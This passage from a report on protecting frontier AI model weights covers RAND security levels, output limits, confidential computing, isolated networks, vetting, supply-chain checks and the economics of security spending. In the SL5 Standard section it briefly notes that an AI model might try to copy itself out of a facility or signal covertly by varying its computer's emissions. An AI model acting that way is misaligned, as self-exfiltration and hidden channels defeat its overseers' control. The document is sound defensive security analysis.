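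Narrow interfaces work against insiders and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. They are probably the most expensive of these four controls, because much of the software researchers use to debug and study models needs full access to the weights, so developers have to rebuild it.

**Approval by more than one person.** At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy of the weights. A lone insider then has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and an outsider has to take over two accounts instead of one. The rule fails if anyone can use an emergency override, or if busy colleagues approve whatever they receive. It adds considerable work for code that engineers change every day, but almost none for full copies of the weights, which should be rare.

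### Insider programmes and outside testing

An insider-threat programme is meant to identify disloyal or vulnerable employees before they steal anything. RAND's version has background checks for all staff, further screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems, and training in recognising and reporting worrying behaviour. The company would also warn employees that it monitors access to the weights and will prosecute theft, which may deter some of them.

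The main figure in favour of having employees report worrying behaviour by colleagues comes from a US Department of Defense report that RAND cites. In almost 40% of cases in which an employee was convicted of removing data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only thieves who were caught, people remember odd behaviour more readily after an arrest, and the figure doesn't show how often honest employees behave the same way. If two people in a workforce of 2,000 are planning a theft, and colleagues report 40% of such people and 1% of everyone else, the security team will receive about 20 false reports and, on average, fewer than one true one. Investigating these fairly takes time, and doing it badly could make a loyal employee disgruntled.

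One advantage of monitoring what people do with data is that it doesn't require anyone to judge a colleague's character. In 2024 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a Google engineer accused of moving AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such transfers leave a trace that software can look for, whether or not colleagues notice anything.

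Outside attack testing, in which a developer pays or invites specialists to break in, differs from the other controls in that it helps only if the developer fixes the flaws they find. At SL2, RAND required a review by an accredited outside firm and a programme that lets independent researchers report flaws. At SL3, it called for an elite team with substantial funding, access to the developer's code, and an employee's login so that the team could also imitate an insider. Such a team can find gaps that attackers of any tier could exploit, up to the team's own level of skill. It can also check whether the other controls work, which matters a good deal because Marsh's results seem to depend heavily on implementation.

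On this evidence, a developer starting from SL1 would do best to begin with hardware keys on every account, fast patching and the removal of exposed services. These controls stop the most numerous attackers and have the best supporting data. The developer would next centralise copies of the weights, shorten access lists and adopt a two-person rule for copying weights, because these measures are fairly cheap and work against insiders as well as outsiders. Rebuilding interfaces and setting up a full insider programme cost more and take longer, but the developer can't put them off indefinitely because the first group of controls hardly affects the risk from its own employees.

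### Three incidents in 2026

Three incidents at leading developers give a rough check on this order. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April an unauthorised group reached the Claude Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began, using access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. This appears to be the contractor case described earlier, in which the contractors never held the weights.

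The most relevant controls here are those on contractors' access. A digital key that expired within hours, or worked only on an approved device, would have been much less useful to an unauthorized user. Closer monitoring might also have helped, since Anthropic didn't learn of the access until near the end of the two weeks it lasted. Until then, the group could use a model with unusual hacking ability, and controls on the weights alone don't prevent that kind of access.

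The second incident involved Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. In October it announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems and said that the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

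The two companies disagree about how serious this was. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours may not cover the whole effort. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it ended the access the same day. Cathedral said that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, which would be proper for a researcher but means that the test doesn't show how much further a real thief could have gone.

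Tighter security for suppliers would have mattered most. RAND's SL2 has the security team review every new supplier, and SL3 requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the developer. Few makers of sales or personnel software are likely to meet that standard, so a developer may have to give them less data or do without them. The choice of product can matter too. Coalition found that companies with exposed devices from Fortinet, a network-equipment maker, were three times as likely to make a claim, though this doesn't prove that the devices were the cause. The information that Cathedral reached could also help someone planning a different attack, since salaries and messages may indicate which employees are unhappy or short of money.

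The episode also counts in favour of outside testing, because Anthropic learned about weaknesses that, as far as it could tell, nobody else had exploited. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral worked under Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws, although Anthropic complained that the startup had not disclosed all of its testing.

The third incident involves a suspected insider. In October, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. OpenAI staff found the recorder plugged into the back of a television around 30 September,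 about two days after it was installed. Cameras had filmed the engineer near the room several times, although he was not authorised to enter it. Prosecutors allege that he went in on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left in another room. These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

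If the allegations are true, the target was speech, which hardware keys, patching and narrow interfaces don't protect. A lock that admitted only authorised staff might have prevented the recorder's installation, and the cameras helped to identify a suspect. RAND's SL3 list includes searches for unauthorised devices, for example once a month, but mainly in places that hold weights. Monthly searches of the conference room would have found the recorder after about two weeks on average, and OpenAI found it sooner. Disabling data on the television's USB port might not have helped, since a recorder may need only the power.

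None of the three incidents reached the weights or seriously tested the controls around them, and these are only the cases that became public. But two of the three began with a contractor or a supplier, which is a good reason to make controlling outside parties' access a high priority.

The table lists the controls in rough order of priority for a developer starting from SL1. The costs are relative judgements based on each control's equipment, staff time and delay.

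| Control | Tiers mainly affected | Strength of evidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login with hardware keys, for every account | OC1, OC2, outside criminals | Strong for single accounts using texts or apps, mixed for whole companies | Low |
| Fast patching and fewer exposed services | OC1, OC2, outside criminals | Fairly strong, but mostly correlations | Moderate |
| Limits on suppliers and contractors | OC2, OC3 | Expert judgement and two incidents | Moderate |
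| Few, central copies of the weights | OC2, OC3 | Expert judgement | Moderate at first, then low |
| Fewer people with access | OC3, especially insiders | Expert judgement, with some support from insurance claims | Low in money, higher in lost research time |
| Approval by more than one person | Insiders, single stolen accounts | Expert judgement | Low for copying weights, moderate for everyday code |
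| Outside attack testing | Any tier up to the testers' own skill | Expert judgement and one incident | Moderate, or high for an elite team |
| Narrow interfaces to the weights | Insiders, stolen accounts | Expert judgement | High |
| Insider-threat programme | Insiders | Expert judgement and one weak statistic | High |

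## Which controls work against state attackers

Most of the controls that stop criminals and insiders run as software on ordinary computers. A login system checks a key, an interface returns answers but not weights, and a monitoring program looks for large transfers. A state with a stock of zero-days may be able to break into those computers and switch the controls off. From SL4 upwards, RAND therefore trusts neither software nor general-purpose hardware at the points where a failure would expose the weights. Protection there has to come from hardware that an intruder can't reprogram, from physical barriers, or from rules that involve several people.

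The developer also has to expect some layers to fail, so RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the developer counts the whole system as failed.

People also have to be able to check the layers, so at SL4 the developer reduces the exposed parts of its systems until staff can review everything that remains, often by hand. RAND suggested a security team of about 100 or more people, including at least ten with direct experience of state-level attacks. It also suggested letting the team veto changes that would weaken security. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for any developer.

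### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a plan for the top level, SL5. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brought together about 100 technical specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, and each control adds to a widely used catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. It covers only buildings, hardware and staff programmes that take years to prepare, because the Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer that met all 43 controls would still need many others.

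Thiergart and colleagues defend against RAND's OC5 adversary, which has about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, but they protect more than RAND did. They include research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, data that an attacker could tamper with before it reaches a model, and outputs that an attacker could use to imitate a model. They also want to prevent sabotage. They count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the facility as a kind of insider, although the draft has no controls specific to that threat.

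The main intended user is a developer that is close to automating AI research and would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption matters because several of the controls are much easier to apply to a model without customers.

The design has two zones. An outer network, with no connection to the outside world, holds most research and development. It also contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated systems that hold the most sensitive models and only the machines that need direct access to their weights. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, though Thiergart and colleagues note that this doesn't imply endorsement. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI developers.

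### Output limits

RAND's SL3 controls limit how much data some researchers can take out. At SL4, a single output limit covers all connections combined, and hardware enforces it, for example with cables that can carry only a little data. Even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't make such a cable carry more data by changing the software.

Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who has defeated every other defence would still need at least 200 days to copy them. Without the limit, copying them over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second would take less than half an hour.

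Those 200 days give the developer time to detect the theft. If the chance of detection is 1% each day, the thief has about a 13% chance of finishing undetected. If the daily chance is 0.1%, that rises to about 82%. A loose limit therefore helps little unless the developer also pays for good monitoring.

RAND advised developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief could copy a compressed version. The table applies this advice to the two-terabyte model, using the 10-gigabyte example and two limits that RAND proposed.

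| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if the copy is a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 20 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's ceiling for an isolated SL5 network) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |

RAND's caution now looks justified. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) found that thieves could compress weights much further than companies normally do, because a thief doesn't need the compressed copy to run efficiently. The paper estimates that this could cut the copying time from months to days. The tests used models far smaller than the leading ones, so the size of the reduction for a frontier model is uncertain. The estimate also assumes that the thief already has unencrypted weights and that the daily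 chance of detection stays constant.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights themselves:

- Extra training can make weights harder to compress. In their test this raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%.
- The developer can rearrange the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a cheap way around this for a single layer of a model, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
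- A hidden watermark can record when and where a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training.

They considered the watermark the most promising because it was cheap and fairly robust, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. It also works only after the theft, when someone examines the stolen copy. That might help in a lawsuit against a company, but nobody could examine a copy that a state ran in secret.

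The main drawback of an output limit is that it also restricts legitimate use. For a service like GPT-4, Brown and colleagues assumed 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That comes to roughly three terabytes a day, which is 300 times the limit in the example and more than the size of the two-terabyte model. One generated image per user would add about 50 times as much data as the text. A developer could compress the answers. It could also spread customers over many sites, but each site would then hold another copy of the weights.

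An internal research model is easier to restrict. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing data-hungry systems inside the enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and sending out summaries instead of full results. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs staff need, so it would fail if small models became dangerous enough to need protection. The draft leaves the actual limit for later work.

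RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this control. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they pictured different uses, since the arithmetic supports the first view for an isolated research model and the second for a mass-market service.

### Confidential computing

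With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. The key never leaves that area, and the chip runs only code that the developer has checked and cryptographically signed. Before receiving any sensitive data, the chip proves its identity and shows which basic software it is running.

If the other defences fail, someone with full control of the surrounding computer still sees only encrypted data, whether they are a dishonest administrator or a foreign intelligence service. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many SL4 controls, but overwhelmingly agreed that this one was an important next step.

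This protection fails if the approved code can return arbitrary numbers from memory instead of only the model's answers. Operations that are harmless on their own can also leak the weights if an intruder runs them in the right combination, and Thiergart and colleagues found that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. They describe two possible solutions. The chip could refuse any sequence of operations that the developer hasn't approved, as a research design called Ascend-CC does. Or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these don't leak the weights, alone or together. It is not yet known whether either method can handle the full range of training and research.

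Commercial chips have other shortcomings. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify code, but Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control both. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. An SL5 chip would need to detect tampering and perhaps erase its data in response, and would encrypt everything it sent to neighbouring chips. The draft's open questions include whether such chips will be available in time.

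RAND proposed a stricter device for models that serve customers at SL5. A sealed, tamper-proof module would hold the weights permanently. It could run or adjust the model but would have no function for releasing them. Banks of these modules could replace ordinary servers. Companies already protect some very valuable encryption keys in a similar way, but a key is tiny, while a frontier model needs many chips working together. RAND knew of no existing version for AI and did not settle how the modules would share weights during training or pass them to new modules.

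In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society which work would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. These rankings support spending on developing both, but they also mean a developer can't yet treat either as a finished product.

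Part of the burden falls on researchers. Inside an enclave, Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive programming, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once. All code must pass tests and be signed before it runs.

### Networks with no outside connection

If no cable or radio link connects a network to the outside, a remote attacker can't log in with a stolen password or exploit an exposed server. The attacker has to recruit someone, enter the building, tamper with equipment before delivery, or hide something in the data that staff bring in. These methods are slower and riskier than remote hacking, and a government has a harder time disowning an agent caught inside a data centre.

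At SL5, RAND calls for keeping weights on such a network except when the model is serving customers. Several people must review and approve any removal of data, and the storage devices used to remove it must be far too small to hold the weights. Staff may not connect an outside device even to repair a critical failure, so the developer has to accept longer breakdowns.

The SL5 Standard has less strict rules for the outer network because machines there can't read the protected weights. Researchers can try new code on it, and AI models can run their own experiments in confined environments. Code must pass checks before it moves into an enclave. The outer network has no public services, so a developer that sells access to the same model would need another way to protect the copies serving its customers.

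The outer network can also span several cities, with long links between them that a state could tap. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in series on each link, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. They are unsure whether this is enough against a state or whether developers would need the higher-grade devices that the US government reserves for itself and its contractors.

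Under the paper's rules, each enclave must fit within a single site and have no direct network connection to another enclave, and any transfer above the output limit must travel on encrypted physical media. That could rule out training one model across several sites, at least with current methods. The rule might be relaxed if someone showed that long-distance links can be secure.

A disconnected network still needs training data, software and other material from outside. The draft requires staff to quarantine all of it until automated tools have screened it for hidden attacks, with people reviewing suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's work. They call for more research but don't know whether it will succeed.

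### Shielded and guarded buildings

Computers give off faint radio signals and cause small changes in their power supply, from which a skilled attacker can sometimes reconstruct data. At SL4, RAND asks only for simple precautions, such as keeping machines that hold weights away from windows, thin shared walls and untrusted devices. At SL5, it calls for protection equivalent to the rooms where US agencies handle their most secret intelligence.

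Thiergart and colleagues adapt the rules for those rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing, radio shielding and filtered power. They forbid windows, wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Racks that hold the most sensitive models get their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The racks need this second shield partly because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its computer's emissions.

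SL4 requires enough guards and electronic checks that one or even two people cannot reach the machines without further approval. At SL5, RAND adds several armed guards and frequent inspections, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden devices. These measures protect against the physical attacks that confidential computing does not currently cover. The ban on unauthorised electronics would also cover a recorder like the one found at OpenAI, if the sensitive conversations took place inside the protected area.

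A protected area large enough to hold an entire frontier data centre would be enormously expensive. Nevo, who also led the RAND report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and recommends government ownership. That estimate covers whole facilities, and large AI data centres are very expensive even without special security, so it doesn't show how much the security alone would add.

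Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Developers could use these to work out practical details that the SL5 draft leaves open, such as how much shielding each rack needs and whether an enclave needs its own room or its own building. The draft also lets a company's security chief certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives as much assurance as a government inspection, and the obvious risk is that a company in a hurry will approve its own work.

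### Graded vetting and two-person rules

A state may find it easier to recruit an employee than to defeat the hardware. The SL5 draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone completes a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. Employees at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and weight custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

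Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. At least one custodian must also take part in approving any operation on the weights. The developer can enforce joint approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

An example shows how much a two-person rule might help. Suppose a developer has 20 custodians and a state has a 1% chance of recruiting each of them, independently. The state then has about an 18% chance of recruiting at least one but only a 1.7% chance of recruiting two or more. In practice, the chance of recruiting two or more is probably higher, since a state can use its first recruit to find another. RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code around the weights take effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees'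 accounts could propose and approve a change overnight.

Keeping a second person in the room at all times adds to staffing costs. The developer could reduce these costs by giving fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, but others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

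Vetting is less certain to work, because a private company can't search intelligence records for a candidate's links to a foreign service. California law makes vetting harder. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an employer there that commissions certain background reports must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the candidate's written permission, and let the candidate request a copy. A candidate working for a foreign service could therefore learn what the company knew. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

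Government help could get around some of this. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting. An agency could keep its evidence secret and give the developer only a recommendation. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be enough for SL5 without such help.

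Rejecting all foreign candidates would be a crude substitute for vetting individuals. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality. Grading the checks by access also limits the harm they do, because only the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most intrusive ones.

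### Supply-chain checks

An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can build in a way to bypass its protections. Software suppliers create a similar risk, and there are many more of them. At SL4, RAND allows only approved programs on devices with sensitive access and requires an audit of the code in their hardware. Graphics chips and network cards were a particularly large gap in 2024. RAND also expected popular machine-learning software to fail a strict review because it depends on so many other programs. At SL5, developers would write their own software or get it from an exceptionally reliable source.

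For hardware, Thiergart and colleagues require developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, extend security terms to subcontractors, and inspect critical components with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They also want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery to check that security features work as promised.

Testing a sample of chips is a good way to catch a fault that affects all of them, but it is likely to miss tampering that affects only a few. If an attacker has altered one chip in 1,000, a developer that tests 100 has only about a 10% chance of including an altered one, and would need to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, the test has to detect the alteration, which a capable state would have designed to look normal.

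Buying from several manufacturers limits the damage any one of them can do, and works well for encryption devices. There may be too few alternatives for AI chips, so the draft calls for multiple manufacturers only where feasible. Some trusted US manufacturing programmes are open only to companies working on government contracts.

### Counting layers against a particular attack

Some attackers face fewer of these controls than others. An isolated network does little to stop a custodian who already works inside, and staff vetting does nothing about an altered chip. The table gives a rough judgement of which controls would still hinder each attacker, assuming each control works as designed.

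| Control | Remote hacker with zero-days | Recruited custodian | Altered AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit in separate hardware | Strong obstacle | Strong for network transfers, weak for carried storage | Strong obstacle |
| Confidential computing | Strong obstacle | Strong, if the approved code can't release weights | Little or none |
| Network with no outside connection | Strong obstacle | Little | Some, since the chip can't easily send data out |
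| Shielded and guarded building | Little | Some, through searches for devices | Some, against radio signals |
| Vetting and two-person rules | Some, against hijacked accounts | Strong if the second person is loyal | Little or none |
| Supply-chain checks | Some, against flawed software | Little | Some |

A developer that wants four independent layers should therefore count them separately for each route and look for parts that several layers share. Memory isolation, code checking and the encryption between chips may all depend on the same AI chip, so an attacker who altered that chip could defeat all three. A slow cable from a different supplier would still restrict what the attacker could send out.

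## Do returns diminish against the strongest attackers?

A developer at SL3 has to decide whether SL4 and SL5 are worth their price. The answer depends on the marginal return, which is the fall in expected loss bought by the next dollar of security spending. One argument for stopping at SL3 runs as follows:

1. Each security level costs much more than the last.
2. The strongest attackers have already paid for their tools, so another attack costs them little.
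3. They can choose among many routes, so if one is blocked they use another.
4. The last dollars a developer spends therefore buy very little protection.

All three premises are partly true, but the conclusion holds only in some circumstances.

### Each level costs much more than the last

RAND wrote that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, and its lists support this. At SL1, a developer mostly buys standard products. RAND advised developers against building their own because doing so would probably add more flaws than it removed. SL4 requires developers to sacrifice far more productivity and convenience. SL5 requires equipment that nobody sold in 2024, and probably help from national security agencies.

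Returns diminish only if costs rise faster than the losses prevented. If moving from SL3 to SL4 costs ten times as much as moving from SL2 to SL3 but prevents ten times as much expected loss, the return per dollar is the same. Stronger attackers may do more damage with what they steal. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, argues that if a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't put much effort into safety without being overtaken. The blog considers SL3 or SL4 very inadequate for such a model, though it adds that strong security isn't needed yet. The return on SL5 therefore depends heavily on which model it protects.

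Some of the spending also protects later models. A shielded building can house each new model in turn, so a developer that counts the building's full cost against its current model will underestimate the return.

### Another attack costs a state little

A state with a stock of zero-days can reuse one at little expense. Capable attackers probably hold several such flaws at any time. RAND pointed to OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic and had 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years.

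But using a secret flaw risks exposing it. If the victim notices the attack, the software's maker can fix the flaw for everyone, and the state can no longer use it against its other targets. Replacements are expensive. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites one broker's 2024 offers of $5–7 million for ways to break into an iPhone and up to $3 million for Google's Chrome browser. Prices had risen as the makers improved their products' security.

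Suppose a tool costs $5 million to replace and each use has a 10% chance of exposing it. Each use then costs the state $500,000 on average, and an operation that needs four such tools costs $2 million. That is a fifth of the largest OC4 budget but only 0.2% of the largest OC5 budget, so the premise is much stronger for top-priority operations than for ordinary ones.

AI may be shortening the life of these tools. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effects on finding and fixing software flaws, cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks. One case can't establish a new rate, but a rise to 50% a year would cut the average wait for rediscovery from more than 17 years to two.

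A forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, raises the possibility that these groups will soon use the flaws they have stockpiled, before someone fixes them, which would make the near future more dangerous. The post also gives reasons to doubt this, including that AI may not find the most valuable flaws. States can also use AI to find replacements, so their stockpiles may not last as long but may be cheaper to rebuild.

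A developer can also make attackers' existing tools less useful. A flaw in a phone or browser doesn't help much against a purpose-built device with a very limited interface. An OC5 team can develop a new attack on that device, but it has to pay for the research.

### There are many ways in

Attackers use a variety of routes in ordinary break-ins. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, in which attackers got in through misused logins in 22% of breaches, software flaws in 20% and phishing in 16%. In the cases the security firm Mandiant investigated, the shares were 33% for software flaws, 16% for stolen logins and 14% for phishing emails. Pesoli and colleagues expect attackers to switch to whichever route is cheapest. A state that wants model weights has more options, because it can also recruit employees or tamper with equipment.

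Many of these routes, however, still require the thief to get a huge file out, whether the thief got in through a browser flaw, a stolen password or an altered chip. If the file is sent over the network, a single limit on how much data can leave obstructs all three attacks. A recruited employee could still carry out a storage device, so the developer also needs searches and strict control of removable media. Even so, guarding a few exits may be easier than closing 38 routes.

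### What RAND's experts believed

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They argued over the details of SL3, where some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

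A developer should pay for SL5 only if its controls would stop or slow some operations that would defeat a lower level. If SL3 already stops everyone, higher levels add no protection. If nothing can hinder OC5 operations, money spent on SL5 is wasted, although SL4 could still be worth buying to stop ordinary state operations.

There is more evidence against the optimistic extreme. RAND believed in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The security reviews that Faisal describes placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 and still found them highly vulnerable to state hackers. Both are expert judgements rather than the results of trying to steal the weights.

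Supporters of the pessimistic extreme can cite RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, which includes US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. These cases show that a large budget can fail, but not how often, because failed attacks rarely become public. The comparison with weight theft is also imperfect, because the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme was sabotage, and the attackers had to get a program in but not terabytes of data out. Having testers with a state's skills attack a pilot SL5 site would provide much better evidence than either side has now.

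The experts also disagreed more at the higher levels about which measures are most effective. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. A developer that wants to save money by buying only the most effective half of the SL4 measures would therefore get different lists from different experts.

### Why returns can rise before they fall

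If an attacker needs only one open route, closing most routes may achieve almost nothing. Suppose a state has five independent routes to the weights, each with an 80% chance of success over a year. The developer can lower that chance to 2% for $20 million per route. After doing this for all five, it can spend another $100 million to halve the chance on every route, and a further $100 million to halve it again.

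| Total spending | Yearly chance of theft | Fall per extra $20 million (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 99.97% | – |
| $20 million | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| $40 million | 99.2% | 0.6 |
| $60 million | 96.2% | 3.0 |
| $80 million | 81.6% | 14.7 |
| $100 million | 9.6% | 71.9 |
| $200 million | 4.9% | 0.9 |
| $300 million | 2.5% | 0.5 |

In this example, protection barely improves with early spending, rises steeply as the developer closes the last attack routes, and then levels off. Returns begin to diminish only after the developer has spent $100 million.

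A developer that reviewed its progress after spending $60 million would find that it had lowered the chance of theft by less than four percentage points. It might reasonably conclude that security spending doesn't work against states, and stop just before the spending that would lower the chance most. But if it knew from the start that it couldn't afford to close all five routes, it would do better to spend the money on whatever most reduces the risk from criminals and insiders.

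The shape of the curve depends on how strong the attacker is. If each of the five routes had only a 5% chance of success and the developer could close it completely, closing them one by one would lower the total chance by between 4.1 and 5.0 percentage points each time, which is nearly a straight line. When some routes are much riskier or cheaper to close than others, a developer facing a weak attacker can start with the routes that reduce risk most per dollar, so its returns diminish from the beginning. The curve starts flat when the attacker is likely to succeed on any route left open, which is the situation the pessimists describe.

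Adding independent layers to a single route, by contrast, brings diminishing returns, because each new layer can stop only the attacks that get past the others. A real programme does both, so its returns may rise while it closes routes and fall while it adds layers.

The greatest weakness of the S-shaped argument is that the developer may not know every route. Suppose the state in the example also has a sixth route with an 80% chance of success. After spending $100 million on the other five, the developer still faces an 82% chance of theft. RAND assumed that states do have methods unknown to its experts, so this is a serious possibility. Developers therefore have good reason to buy controls that work whichever route the attacker used, such as output limits, before perfecting the defences on individual routes.

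The best-known economic model of security spending, which Gordon and Loeb introduced in 2002, leaves out the flat start. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that the original model assumes returns diminish from the first dollar, so its spending rule may not apply to a developer in this position. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds instead that the best amount to spend doesn't always change smoothly and can be as high as the entire potential loss.

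### Benefits when theft can't be prevented

A developer can reduce expected loss by delaying a theft as well as by making it less likely, because stolen models lose value as others catch up. Suppose an immediate theft would do $1 billion of damage, and the damage halves with every six months of delay, so that a theft a year later would do $250 million. Even if the theft is certain to succeed eventually, a year's delay reduces expected loss as much as cutting the chance of an immediate theft from 100% to 25%.

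Some evidence suggests that models do age this quickly. Lbath and colleagues compared scores on twelve security benchmarks and found that open-weight models match closed ones about eight months later. They also cite estimates of four to seven months from AISI and the research group Epoch AI. In a test of writing attacks on web browsers, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 14%. GLM came out only four months after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos. A state that took a year to steal Mythos would have gained little hacking ability beyond what it could download for free.

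China may not need to wait until it can download a model with similar hacking abilities. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments expect China to have such models within slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already.

These figures cover hacking and may not apply to other dangerous abilities. Open-weight models could also fall further behind, particularly if leading developers keep their best models for internal research. A stolen model would then stay valuable for longer, and a year's delay would prevent a smaller share of the damage.

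It also matters whether a defense delays only the first theft or every theft. If a state needs a year to break in but then stays hidden, it can take the next model as soon as training ends. RAND noted that most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. An output limit slows the copying of every new model, so the developer keeps some of its lead even over an intruder already inside.

Security spending can also help the developer detect an attack. Suppose a state can defeat all eight layers of an SL5 system, but has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm at each. The chance of at least one alarm is about 57%. The developer can cut the intruder off if the alarm comes early enough, and even after a theft it can warn the government and other companies about what the thief can now do. However, Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone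 disclosed the flaw. A developer therefore needs controls that delay an intruder long enough for its monitoring to work.

Better security can also make a state use scarce resources. Even the leading states can run far fewer OC5 operations than OC4 ones. If SL4 stops most OC4 operations, a state that wants the weights has to make them one of its top priorities and give up another target. Some states will do so for a powerful enough model, but others won't. SL4 can therefore lower the chance of theft even if every OC5 operation would succeed.

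### Whether AI tools help defenders

Security spending has to rise a long way before it adds much protection against the strongest attackers, because closing every route of attack takes so much work. AI tools that find and fix software flaws could make some of that work much cheaper.

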